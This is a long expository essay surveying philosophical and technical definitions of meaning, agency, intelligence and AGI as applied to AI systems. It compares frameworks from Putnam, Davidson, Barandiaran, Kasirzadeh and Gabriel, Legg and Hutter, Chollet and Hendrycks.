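Even there the argument proves too much. In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid called "water" there has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and a double on the other planet could have had all the same thoughts and no way of telling which liquid they were talking about. Most philosophers accept that their words still referred to different liquids, because each had dealt with a different one. Nissani can reply that an LLM hasn't dealt with any liquid. But people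 in one particular world wrote its training text, and Mandelkern and Linzen's question about Peano was whether that kind of indirect link is enough for words to refer.

Nissani also claims that LLMs have nothing corresponding to the set of concepts. As evidence for it in humans, he cites brain cells that respond to one person across different kinds of stimulus, such as the "Jennifer Aniston" cells. The Golden Gate Bridge feature closely resembles these cells, but it was found in a model that also processes images, so it doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

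An experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, which van Duijn and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing the ambiguity. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 a grid written out as text, with a few examples of which way "left" or "north" pointed. The model then used other direction words correctly, even when they had rotated the whole grid, but not when they had scrambled the directions. Even if text alone leaves open what a set of words stands for, a few examples may settle what the rest of them stand for.

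## What is claimed when an AI system is called an agent?

In AI, a system that acts on the world is usually called an "agent", whether or not it understands anything. People use the word in at least five ways. One covers a thermostat, while another probably excludes every machine built so far. Two people can therefore agree about everything a program does and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

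### From thermostats to reasons

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) uses "agent" most loosely, for anything we can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. A thermostat qualifies because it has a thermometer and a switch. Such a broad term is useful in a textbook because it covers anything whose behaviour an engineer might have to design, but calling something an agent in this sense tells us almost nothing about it.

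Philosophers usually use "agent" to mean a being that acts for reasons. On the view Donald Davidson made standard in the 1960s, taking an umbrella is an action if a desire to stay dry and a belief that it will rain cause you to take it. They have to cause it in the right way, and nobody has managed to say exactly what that way is. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and realises that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go on purpose.

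Some philosophers doubt that agency needs prior intentions. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) mention some who count spontaneous acts as agency, such as jumping up to dance when music starts. Others, following Harry Frankfurt, stress the ability to judge one's own desires. A person, unlike a dog, can notice that she eats when she is anxious and resolve to stop. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own account does not require humanlike beliefs and desires, so a robot that finds its way across a room can count as an agent.

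Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. With a chess computer, someone taking the *physical stance* works from its circuits and voltages, and someone taking the *design stance* works from what its program is supposed to do. Someone taking the *intentional stance* assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then works out what a rational player would do. This often lets a person who has never seen the code predict that the computer will rescue a threatened queen. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, so he thought it a mistake to begin by looking for them inside the system.

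Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that behaviour is a poor guide to what is going on inside a system. The best poker player at the table can lose because of bad cards, and we call her the best because of what she would have done with other cards. This is a good reason not to judge by the result of one game, but it is less of a problem for Dennett, because the intentional stance also predicts what she would do with other cards. Kagan and colleagues disagree with him more deeply in thinking that two systems could differ in agency even if they would behave alike in all circumstances.

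### The biologist's agent

Biologists speak of agency in organisms without brains, and even in single cells. In the late 1950s, David Rogers filmed a white blood cell chasing a bacterium among red blood cells and engulfing it. The John Templeton Foundation (2023) describes agency as the capacity to make goal-directed changes to oneself and one's environment, but acknowledges that biologists have no widely accepted theory of what it is or how it arises.

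*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets out three conditions for agency, and several of the AI researchers discussed below have borrowed from this definition. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings (*individuality*), it must be an active source of its interactions with them (*interactional asymmetry*), and those interactions must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself (*normativity*).

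Their examples show what each condition rules out. A gas in a container fails on individuality, because only the container holds it together. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body but serve no norm of the person's, so they are not actions. A kitten being warmed by its mother has a norm, since it needs to stay within a certain temperature range, but the mother does the warming. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions, because it makes its own membrane, drives its own movement, and dies if it fails to find food.

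Interactional asymmetry is the hardest of these to pin down. Someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it undergo nearly the same physical process, with gravity doing most of the work in both cases. Barandiaran and colleagues express the difference with three equations, in which S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment:

- dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
- dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
- Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

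The first two equations are symmetrical. Under a set of background conditions Q, how each side changes depends on both sides. The third equation adds that, during some interval T, the agent's own state changes some of those conditions. The diver's leg muscles change one condition, contact with the ground, and gravity then moves the diver. The agent doesn't need to supply most of the energy or be in control all the time, so a gliding bird can also be acting.

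In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and conclude that language models fall "decisively short". People maintain the system, and it is unclear whether the system is the text, the network or the hardware. Its standards come from a training objective that someone else chose, and it doesn't have to do anything to keep existing. It also mostly reacts to prompts, though they grant that wrapping a model in a program with memory and tools makes it somewhat less reactive. They therefore propose saying that machines carry out *operations* and agents perform *actions*, and using "task" for something either can do.

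### The product label

In business, an "agent" is usually a language model that runs in a loop and uses tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite Salesforce's ambition to deploy a billion of them by the end of 2025. In a survey by IBM and Morning Consult, 99 per cent of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or building agents. How much supervision a product needs can't be judged from the label "agent", so it makes sense to ask.

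According to Wissuchek and Zschech's *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), academics who wanted a less ambiguous term have turned to "agentic". The adjective makes it easier to speak of degrees, but it is still ambiguous, as Wissuchek and Zschech's own definition shows. They take normativity from Barandiaran and colleagues as one of their four conditions, and find that systems based on large models meet all four more fully than earlier kinds of AI. *Transforming Agency* denies that language models have normativity at all. But Wissuchek and Zschech use "normativity" to mean only that goals guide a system's behaviour, and they accept that users set those goals at first. Barandiaran means that the norms arise from the system's own struggle to keep going. Neither side thinks that a chatbot has to keep itself alive, so on this point they disagree only about what "normativity"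 means.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes autonomy about means, where a system works out how to reach a goal it was given, from autonomy about ends, where it generates its own goals. The paper's term "functional agency" concerns means. A system has functional agency if it acts towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. A thermostat lacks functional agency because it can't adapt. If someone mistakenly wired it to a cooler instead of a heater, it would go on cooling a cold room.

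Some of the disagreement remains after this translation. Barandiaran and Almendros infer from the missing norms that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it. This prediction about behaviour looks doubtful for a coding agent that runs a test, reads the error message and rewrites its code without further instructions. They could fairly reply that the test is still somebody else's standard, but then the missing norms would no longer explain an observable failure.

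*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) divides agency into levels and notes that researchers may disagree about which level counts as agency. According to the paper, most work based on the intentional stance starts at level 1 and moves up, while philosophers who write about morality and free will typically assume level 4. The claim that AI systems are agents can therefore seem trivial to someone who has the lowest level in mind and absurd to someone who has the highest in mind.

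### Profiles instead of a verdict

One option is to describe the degree to which a system has each of several properties, rather than ask whether it is an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions from computer science and choose four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5.

*Autonomy* is the ability to act without outside direction. Its levels, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars, run from A.0, where the system can only do what its principal (the person or people in charge of it) dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. *Efficacy* combines how much the system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Complete control of a simulation scores E.3, and so does a slight influence on the physical world. *Goal complexity* ranges from no goal, through a single goal that the system pursues directly, to the ability to generate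 new goals. *Generality* ranges from G.0 for no ability, through G.1 for a single task, to G.5 for every cognitive task that people can do.

They scored four systems. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets A.3 for autonomy but only E.1 and G.1, because it can affect nothing except a game of Go. A Waymo self-driving car gets A.4 and E.4 but G.2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3. ChatGPT-3.5, which had no tools, is a level lower on everything except generality. A model's profile can thus change when a developer gives it a web browser.

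Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, look at what goes on in the system. They list seven capacities:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals and putting resources into reaching them.
3. Expectation: using both of these to assign an expected value to each available behaviour.
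4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour on the basis of those values or some other criterion.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: carrying out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when things turn out differently from what the system expected, and revising its expectations.
7. Autonomy: doing all this more or less without outside control.

Chai and Railton call these capacities a *functional kind*, meaning that they belong together because of what they enable a system to do in combination. A goal is of little use to a system that can't detect whether it is getting closer, and detecting this is of little use if the system can't change course. Each capacity comes in degrees, so a system has a profile for agency too.

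The table applies both accounts to five cases. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored only the chatbot, specifically ChatGPT-3.5. Each of the other scores is the level whose description best fits the case.

| Case | Four dimensions | Seven capacities |
|---|---|---|
| Motion-sensitive light switch | A.1, E.3, GC.0 or GC.1, G.1 | Detects movement and gives a fixed response |
| Sponge larva | A.5, E.3, GC.2, G.1 | Swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle, but cannot plan |
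| Robot vacuum cleaner | A.4, E.3, GC.2, G.1 | Learns a map of the room, checks for dust, and starts and stops by itself |
| Chatbot without tools | A.2, E.2, GC.3, G.3 | Represents a great deal, but only reacts to prompts |
| Coding agent that works for hours | A.3 or A.4, E.3, GC.4, G.3 | Plans, uses tools and corrects itself after feedback, towards a goal that a person set |

Some of these scores are odd. The light switch matches the coding agent on efficacy and scores higher than the chatbot, because it changes something physical without human help. The larva gets full autonomy only because nobody is in charge of it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their scales for regulating AI, so a larva is an unfair test, and they concede that the efficacy scores are only rough guides. But the coding agent is within their subject, and it fits none of their three environments well. The internet is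 neither a resettable simulation nor a physical space, and the agent can delete files without going through a human.

Chai and Railton's account gives a more natural ranking. They don't credit the switch with much agency, but see little reason not to call the larva or the vacuum cleaner an agent, since the behaviour of each is best explained as organised around a task. A grain of sand might trace the same path as the larva, but only because the current carries it. Chai and Railton are more reluctant to call early versions of ChatGPT agents, which could write a poem on request but initiated nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by contrast, score the chatbot well above the vacuum cleaner on goal complexity and generality.

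The accounts differ because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mainly want to know what a system could do to the world and how closely someone should watch it, while Chai and Railton want to know how the system is organised. A regulator could reasonably use the first account and a cognitive scientist the second. Neither account includes a threshold for how much of each property makes something an agent, and Chai and Railton consider the search for a canonical definition unpromising.

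Of the older definitions, Russell and Norvig's counts all five cases as agents, Barandiaran and colleagues' counts only the larva, and Davidson's might count none. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a robot usually counts as a unit only because its parts are fastened together and its designer finds it useful.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Filling in the table involved some choices. The light switch got A.1 because it performs one automated task, but one could argue for A.5, since that task is its whole job and it works unsupervised. Its goal complexity depends on whether "light the room when someone moves" is the switch's goal or only the electrician's. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices. They split the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues into four properties and try to show that each requires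 a prior commitment. They call the set of all four commitments a *reference frame*.

The first property is a boundary between the system and its environment. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. In software, one can draw the boundary around an entire neural network or around its last few layers, and the best action for the "agent" can depend on that choice. In a coding agent, the network by itself only turns text into probabilities, so deleting a file also requires the program that runs the network's tool requests.

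The system must also be the source of its own actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. To draw this distinction formally, researchers describe a situation as a set of variables that cause one another, and whether a system counts as the source can depend on which variables they include. In a model that contains only the room's temperature and the heating, a thermostat looks like the source of changes in the heating. If the model also includes the householder who chose the setting, the thermostat looks more like an intermediate step between the householder and the heating.

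The third property is having a goal, but anything can be said to have one. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock can be said to have the goal of rolling downhill. The same problem arises mathematically in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where researchers try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. They represent the goal as a reward function R, which gives each outcome a score, and look for an R under which the observed behaviour earns the highest possible total. But if R is 0 for every outcome, all behaviour earns 0, so any behaviour is optimal. To exclude such empty answers, researchers must add a principle that the behaviour itself doesn't supply, such as preferring simple goals.

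Finally, the system must adapt. A fixed rule that maps each situation to an action could count as adapting, because its actions vary with the situation, or as not adapting, because it always does the same thing in the same situation. The same ambiguity arises for a coding agent. Its network's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so the same text always yields the same probabilities, but its later actions depend on what it read earlier in the task.

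Kagan and colleagues reply that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is a property of the perspective and not an objective feature of a system. That doesn't follow, because a property can be relative to a frame and still be objective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour through a train going at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track, and both figures would be correct even if nobody had measured them.

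Kagan and colleagues want to replace perspective with a measurement of how a system processes information. Class I systems have no memory, Class II systems have memory but follow fixed rules, and Class III systems have rules that change with their past activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. But the paper lists "classical on/off thermostats" under Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" under Class II, and bang-bang control means switching fully on and off. The difference they have in mind may be that a thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has to keep track of whether it is on when the room is at 20, which is a kind of memory. If so, the thermostat's class depends on how much detail the description includes, as Abel and colleagues would predict.

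Barandiaran and colleagues gave a better argument in 2009. If an agent needs an observer to draw its boundary, and the observer is also an agent, then the observer needs another observer, and so on forever. They conclude that a genuine agent must draw its own boundary, as a bacterium does by making its membrane. Abel and colleagues start from this definition but require only that the system *have* a boundary, so their point about Bohr's stick doesn't show that the bacterium's boundary is up to us. Abel and colleagues can answer that somebody still had to decide that a self-produced boundary is the kind that matters. The regress also starts only if an observer must actually be present, and the passenger has a speed relative to the track even if nobody is standing beside it.

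So relativity alone doesn't make agency arbitrary. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible, and if there is a good principle, the choice isn't arbitrary. They suggest that Dennett's intentional stance might supply one, namely to choose the frame that best predicts or explains. That principle would rule out calling the rock an agent, because ascribing a wish to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity. Saying that the coding agent "is trying to get the tests to pass", however, lets us predict a great deal that nobody could work out from billions of weights. Dennett held that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

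Abel and colleagues have no rule for converting agency from one frame to another, as physicists have for speed. They say they have yet to define a frame mathematically or prove their claim. Some of their supporting claims are also only that two plausible frames give different answers in some cases, so a healthy adult might still count as an agent in every frame that anyone would seriously propose. For now, the argument is best taken as advice to state one's boundary and one's standard for a goal before saying whether a system is an agent.

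### The dispute over natural kinds

If some frames are better than others, perhaps it is because they pick out a real division in nature between agents and other things. AI-safety researchers argued about this in an online exchange in 2026. The sceptic who began it held that agency is a useful construct, like money or weeds, and not a natural kind. The sceptic worried that people who forget this assume there is such a thing as a perfect agent, generally one that maximises a single measure of value, and regard every actual agent as an imperfect version of it. They then expect AI systems to approach the ideal as they improve. The sceptic preferred to see agency as built up from other things, such as maintaining a boundary, modelling oneself and processing information, without an ideal form that it develops towards.

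The sceptic's argument was modelled on Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit imagined a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, or two copies, and asked whether either would be you. He thought that once we know how the copies' memories, intentions and character connect with yours, there is no further fact about whether a copy is the same person. Those connections, which he called relation R, are what matters. Similarly, the sceptic argued that once we know how a system makes decisions and acts on them, there is no further fact about whether it is really an agent. The word "agent" summarises those facts well enough for people, but may mislead when we apply it to an AI system.

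Parfit's duplicates are persuasive because they separate things that normally go together, such as being psychologically continuous with someone and being the only person who is. The five cases in the table separate features of agency in a similar way. The larva steers itself without being able to plan, and the chatbot can write a plan that it doesn't begin to carry out. But Parfit didn't conclude that relation R is a mere convention, and someone could accept the analogy and still think that the facts that the word "agent" describes form a natural pattern.

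A critic in the exchange objected that the sceptic had never said what standard a natural kind has to meet. On a view that goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, a kind is natural if it plays a useful role in our best science, and agency meets that standard about as well as many other concepts in biology. A stricter standard that excluded agency might also exclude species. The sceptic answered that a natural kind should have a clear boundary, or be a clear property that things have to some extent, but then conceded that what we find clear depends largely on our interests. This concession weakens the claim that agency isn't a natural kind a good deal. If what counts as a natural kind depends on our interests, that claim no longer sets agency apart from most other scientific concepts.

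The same critic added that the arguments about maximising a single value are about rationality rather than agency. Many accounts of agency don't mention rationality, including those of Chai and Railton and of Barandiaran and colleagues. The sceptic partly agreed, but suspected that many people tacitly assume agents will try to become rational. How far the mathematics supports that assumption is a question for the formal theories of goals.

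The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed another standard, which suits the case better than any that the participants stated. He held that some natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is required, and the boundaries can be vague. If Chai and Railton are right that their seven capacities support one another, agency could be a kind in this sense. Researchers could test this by checking whether systems that gain some of the capacities tend to gain the rest. The evidence from AI is mixed. AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well but takes no actions, while coding agents acquired planning, tool use and self-correction all within a few years.

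Another reply was that selection and training favour goal-directed systems, whatever we call them. Evolution selects for animals that find food and avoid danger. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earned a reward, and companies can make a lot of money from a system that pursues a business goal by itself. The sceptic accepted that these pressures exist but thought them weaker than people suppose. Evolution often stops at solutions that are good enough, and people in companies also care about status, reputation and one another.

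If the reply is right, it identifies the sort of mechanism that Boyd's standard requires, but this mechanism favours agency in only some senses. Customers pay for code that works, which encourages developers to build systems that plan, use tools and persist. That demand gives developers much less reason to build systems that grow their own parts or judge their own desires. The mechanism could therefore make agents in the developer's sense common without producing any in Barandiaran's or Frankfurt's.

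## Can intelligence be defined without knowing how it works?

Some definitions of intelligence describe a result, such as doing well at many different tasks. Others describe a process, such as building a model of the world and planning with it. Medicine has definitions of both kinds. A painkiller is any drug that relieves pain, whereas an opioid is one that acts on particular receptors in nerve cells. People recognised painkillers for thousands of years before anyone knew about receptors. Similarly, nobody knows in detail how brains or large neural networks produce intelligence, so the best-known proposals define it by its results.

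### A score across every environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common. Most concern an individual trying to succeed at something in surroundings they can't fully predict. Legg and Hutter condensed these definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, and allow that capacities humans don't have could also produce it.

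To express this mathematically, they have the agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads up, sees the coins, and wins a dollar if the guess was right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are biased, an agent that keeps count may discover this and do better with another guess.

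The universal intelligence of an agent is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could work out and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
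- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four terms, but its next term is 58. We count 10 as the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler.

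The formula gives sensible results in some easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low, because it can only play chess and chess is a fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. They think a person might not score very high either compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for the input from our senses. That would be a large departure from the everyday concept of intelligence, and Carnap would have accepted it only if the new concept proved very fruitful.

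### Does the ranking depend on the computer?

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities 1, 2 and 3, so that their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in them, and agent B scores 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8. Their totals are:

- A: 0.9/2 + 0.1/4 + 0/8 = 0.475
- B: 0.3/2 + 0.8/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.45

A is slightly ahead, although B does far better in two of the three environments. Now reverse the complexities, so that the first environment has complexity 3 and the third has complexity 1:

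- A: 0.9/8 + 0.1/4 + 0/2 = 0.1375
- B: 0.3/8 + 0.8/4 + 0.8/2 = 0.6375

B now wins easily, although neither agent has changed. A different reference machine could reverse the complexities, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A programming language with a built-in command for chess could describe the game in a few bits, while most languages would need a page of rules.

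Legg and Hutter point out that complexity is nearly independent of the machine. A program of fixed length can translate one machine's language into another's, so changing machines adds at most that length to any complexity. This is a good defence when people use complexity to describe long strings of data, since 100 extra bits hardly matter to a string that needs a billion. But the weights shrink exponentially as complexity grows, so an extra 100 bits divides a weight by 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰. In the toy case, a change of two bits reversed the ranking.

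Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which that agent scores as close as you like to the maximum. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but permanently stops giving rewards once it acts. If the machine gives nearly all the weight to this environment, doing nothing is close to the best policy. Hutter designed AIXI, a theoretical agent, to get the highest possible score, but it can score close to zero on a measure built in the same way to penalise its first move.

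Leike and Hutter say that these machines are contrived, and doing nothing would presumably score badly on any machine that an engineer would choose. But nobody has found a principle that picks out the natural machines. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by looking at how easily machines can simulate one another, and the stable distribution he sought does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that translate easily into some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. People who rank agents by such a score have to defend their choice of machine, as with Abel and colleagues' frames for agency.

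Even with the machine fixed, simple environments dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) observes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments at or below 100.

Another of Legg and Hutter's examples shows how much the weights matter. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Players who answer yes get the note. After a dozen rounds any intelligent player will be answering yes, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. So an intelligent agent needn't succeed in every case, as long as it does what is most likely to succeed, and in their theory the weights determine what is likely. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)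 supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, so anyone who shares that view needs another way to justify the weights.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can find the shortest program for everything. Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a flaw in their definition, which they compare with the definition of randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. They argue that it is better to define the ideal and then look for better tests of it. This is a good argument against operational definitions in general. But when Legg and Veness (2011) tried to build a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they found that getting from the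 definition to a test was "not straightforward". Any such test must also use a particular reference machine.

### Charging for practice and prior knowledge

A system can also get a high score without learning anything. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could do well by storing AIXI's actions in a table that covers enough time steps, since later rewards add very little to the score. Most people would credit whoever filled in the table for this agent's performance.

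Some researchers count such systems as intelligent. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) thinks Legg and Hutter's formula suits image generators poorly because they have no clear environment, goal or reward. He defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones. The more closely the new examples resemble the originals, the more intelligent the system is with respect to that concept. Suppose judges give real Studio Ghibli frames an average of 0.90 for authenticity and a chatbot's imitations 0.86. The gap is 0.04, so the chatbot passes with those judges if the tolerance is 0.05. A system that only memorises can qualify, and so can a model that can no longer learn. But Ng also accepts that a species shows intelligence when it produces another generation of offspring, which makes the word too broad to distinguish much.

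François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, goes the other way and defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill, on this view, is "merely the output of the process of intelligence". Chollet's measure takes account of four things besides the skill itself:

- the scope, meaning the range of tasks that the measure covers;
- priors, meaning what the system already had built in that helps with a task;
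- experience, meaning how much practice or data it gets;
- generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the final test differs from what the system has prepared for.

If we leave out some weights and averages, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Two hypothetical programs both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors worth 10 units. The first uses 90 units of experience and scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (10 + 90) = 0.004. The second uses 990 units and scores 0.0004. They are equally skilled, but the first is ten times as intelligent with respect to this task. The agent with the table would score very low, because the whole table counts as a prior.

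Legg and Hutter's formula rewards fast learning to some extent, since an agent that learns slowly misses early rewards. But it doesn't account for the resources that went into the abilities and knowledge the agent started with, including everything it learned before the test. This matters a great deal for LLMs, which are trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime before they reach the user.

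However, priors and experience are hard to measure. The formal version of Chollet's definition also uses the lengths of programs, so it still has the problems of calculation and of choosing a machine. It also requires a choice of scope. Chollet chooses human tasks and says that researchers should compare general AI with people, with both starting from similar knowledge. Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid a human-centred definition, but Chollet's choice is at least stated openly and easy to understand.

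Some people doubt that efficiency is the whole of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* asks whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn new things faster, while the adult can do far more. The psychologist Raymond Cattell called the general ability to deal with new problems *fluid intelligence* and acquired knowledge and skill *crystallised intelligence*. Once people use these terms to say exactly what they believe about the child, they may have nothing left to dispute. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency but finds it hard to deny that learning efficiently is one manifestation of it.

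Turning the definition into a test creates a further risk. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that are easy for people but hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzles.

### How general is general?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. A more exact definition has to specify which tasks count and which people the AI must match. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes a scale with two dimensions that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

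As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scale, a general system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system does better than everyone. Narrow systems get the same labels for their own tasks, so the Go program AlphaGo is a "Virtuoso Narrow AI". General systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale has just two settings for generality, narrow and general, so they proposed the longer scale described earlier.

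DeepMind deliberately defined its levels without regard to how a system does its tasks, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. The levels still depend on which tasks are listed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, argues that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack good comparisons with human performance. It proposes starting from a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

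Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take such a list from psychology. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. For over a century, psychologists have given people large sets of tests and used a statistical method called *factor analysis* to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain why certain scores tend to rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory organises the abilities found this way into a hierarchy of broad and narrow ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted it into ten domains worth 10 per cent each, and a system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI.

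| Domain (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

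Newer models have since replaced both. The definition describes tasks rather than listing fixed questions, so anyone can score a newer model by hand.

The profile is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but nothing for storing long-term memories. A model with that gap and perfect scores in everything else would get 90 per cent, although it couldn't learn a new job. The total also depends on how the domains are weighted, and Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to emphasise breadth. If memory storage counted for half and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's total would fall to about 32 per cent. But no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 scores at least as high in every domain. Weights could change the order of the toy agents A and B, because each beat the other somewhere.

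Another problem is that the ten domains come from studying how abilities vary among people. Only rare neurological patients do well in mathematics but can't form new memories, whereas a standard commercial AI product can have the same combination. A test score that is a good sign of wider ability in people may therefore be a poor sign of it in machines.

People who agree on an AI's score on every test can still disagree about whether it is AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI'* includes a definition that requires an AI to be better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, which is a far higher standard than matching a well-educated adult. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that both the psychometric definitions and Chollet's leave unclear whether an AGI must set its own goals or only do tasks when prompted. These disagreements are about the meaning of a word, but they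 can have serious consequences when a forecast or a contract depends on it.

### What an outcome leaves unexplained

All these definitions concern what a system achieves or how efficiently it comes to achieve it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, has complained that such definitions make it clearer what people are talking about but harder to understand how and why it might come about. His examples include Legg's definition of intelligence and Holden Karnofsky's "transformative AI", roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers have some idea which factors affect whether someone will build an AGI, but whether AI becomes transformative also depends on politics, economics and much else, and the definition doesn't help them decide which of these to study.

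Adam Shimi, another AI alignment researcher, replied that people are confused about what outcome they want, so defining it comes first and helps them search for processes that lead to it. He agreed that defining the outcome isn't enough. Someone else asked whether it isn't better to name an outcome than to make up a story about a process nobody understands.

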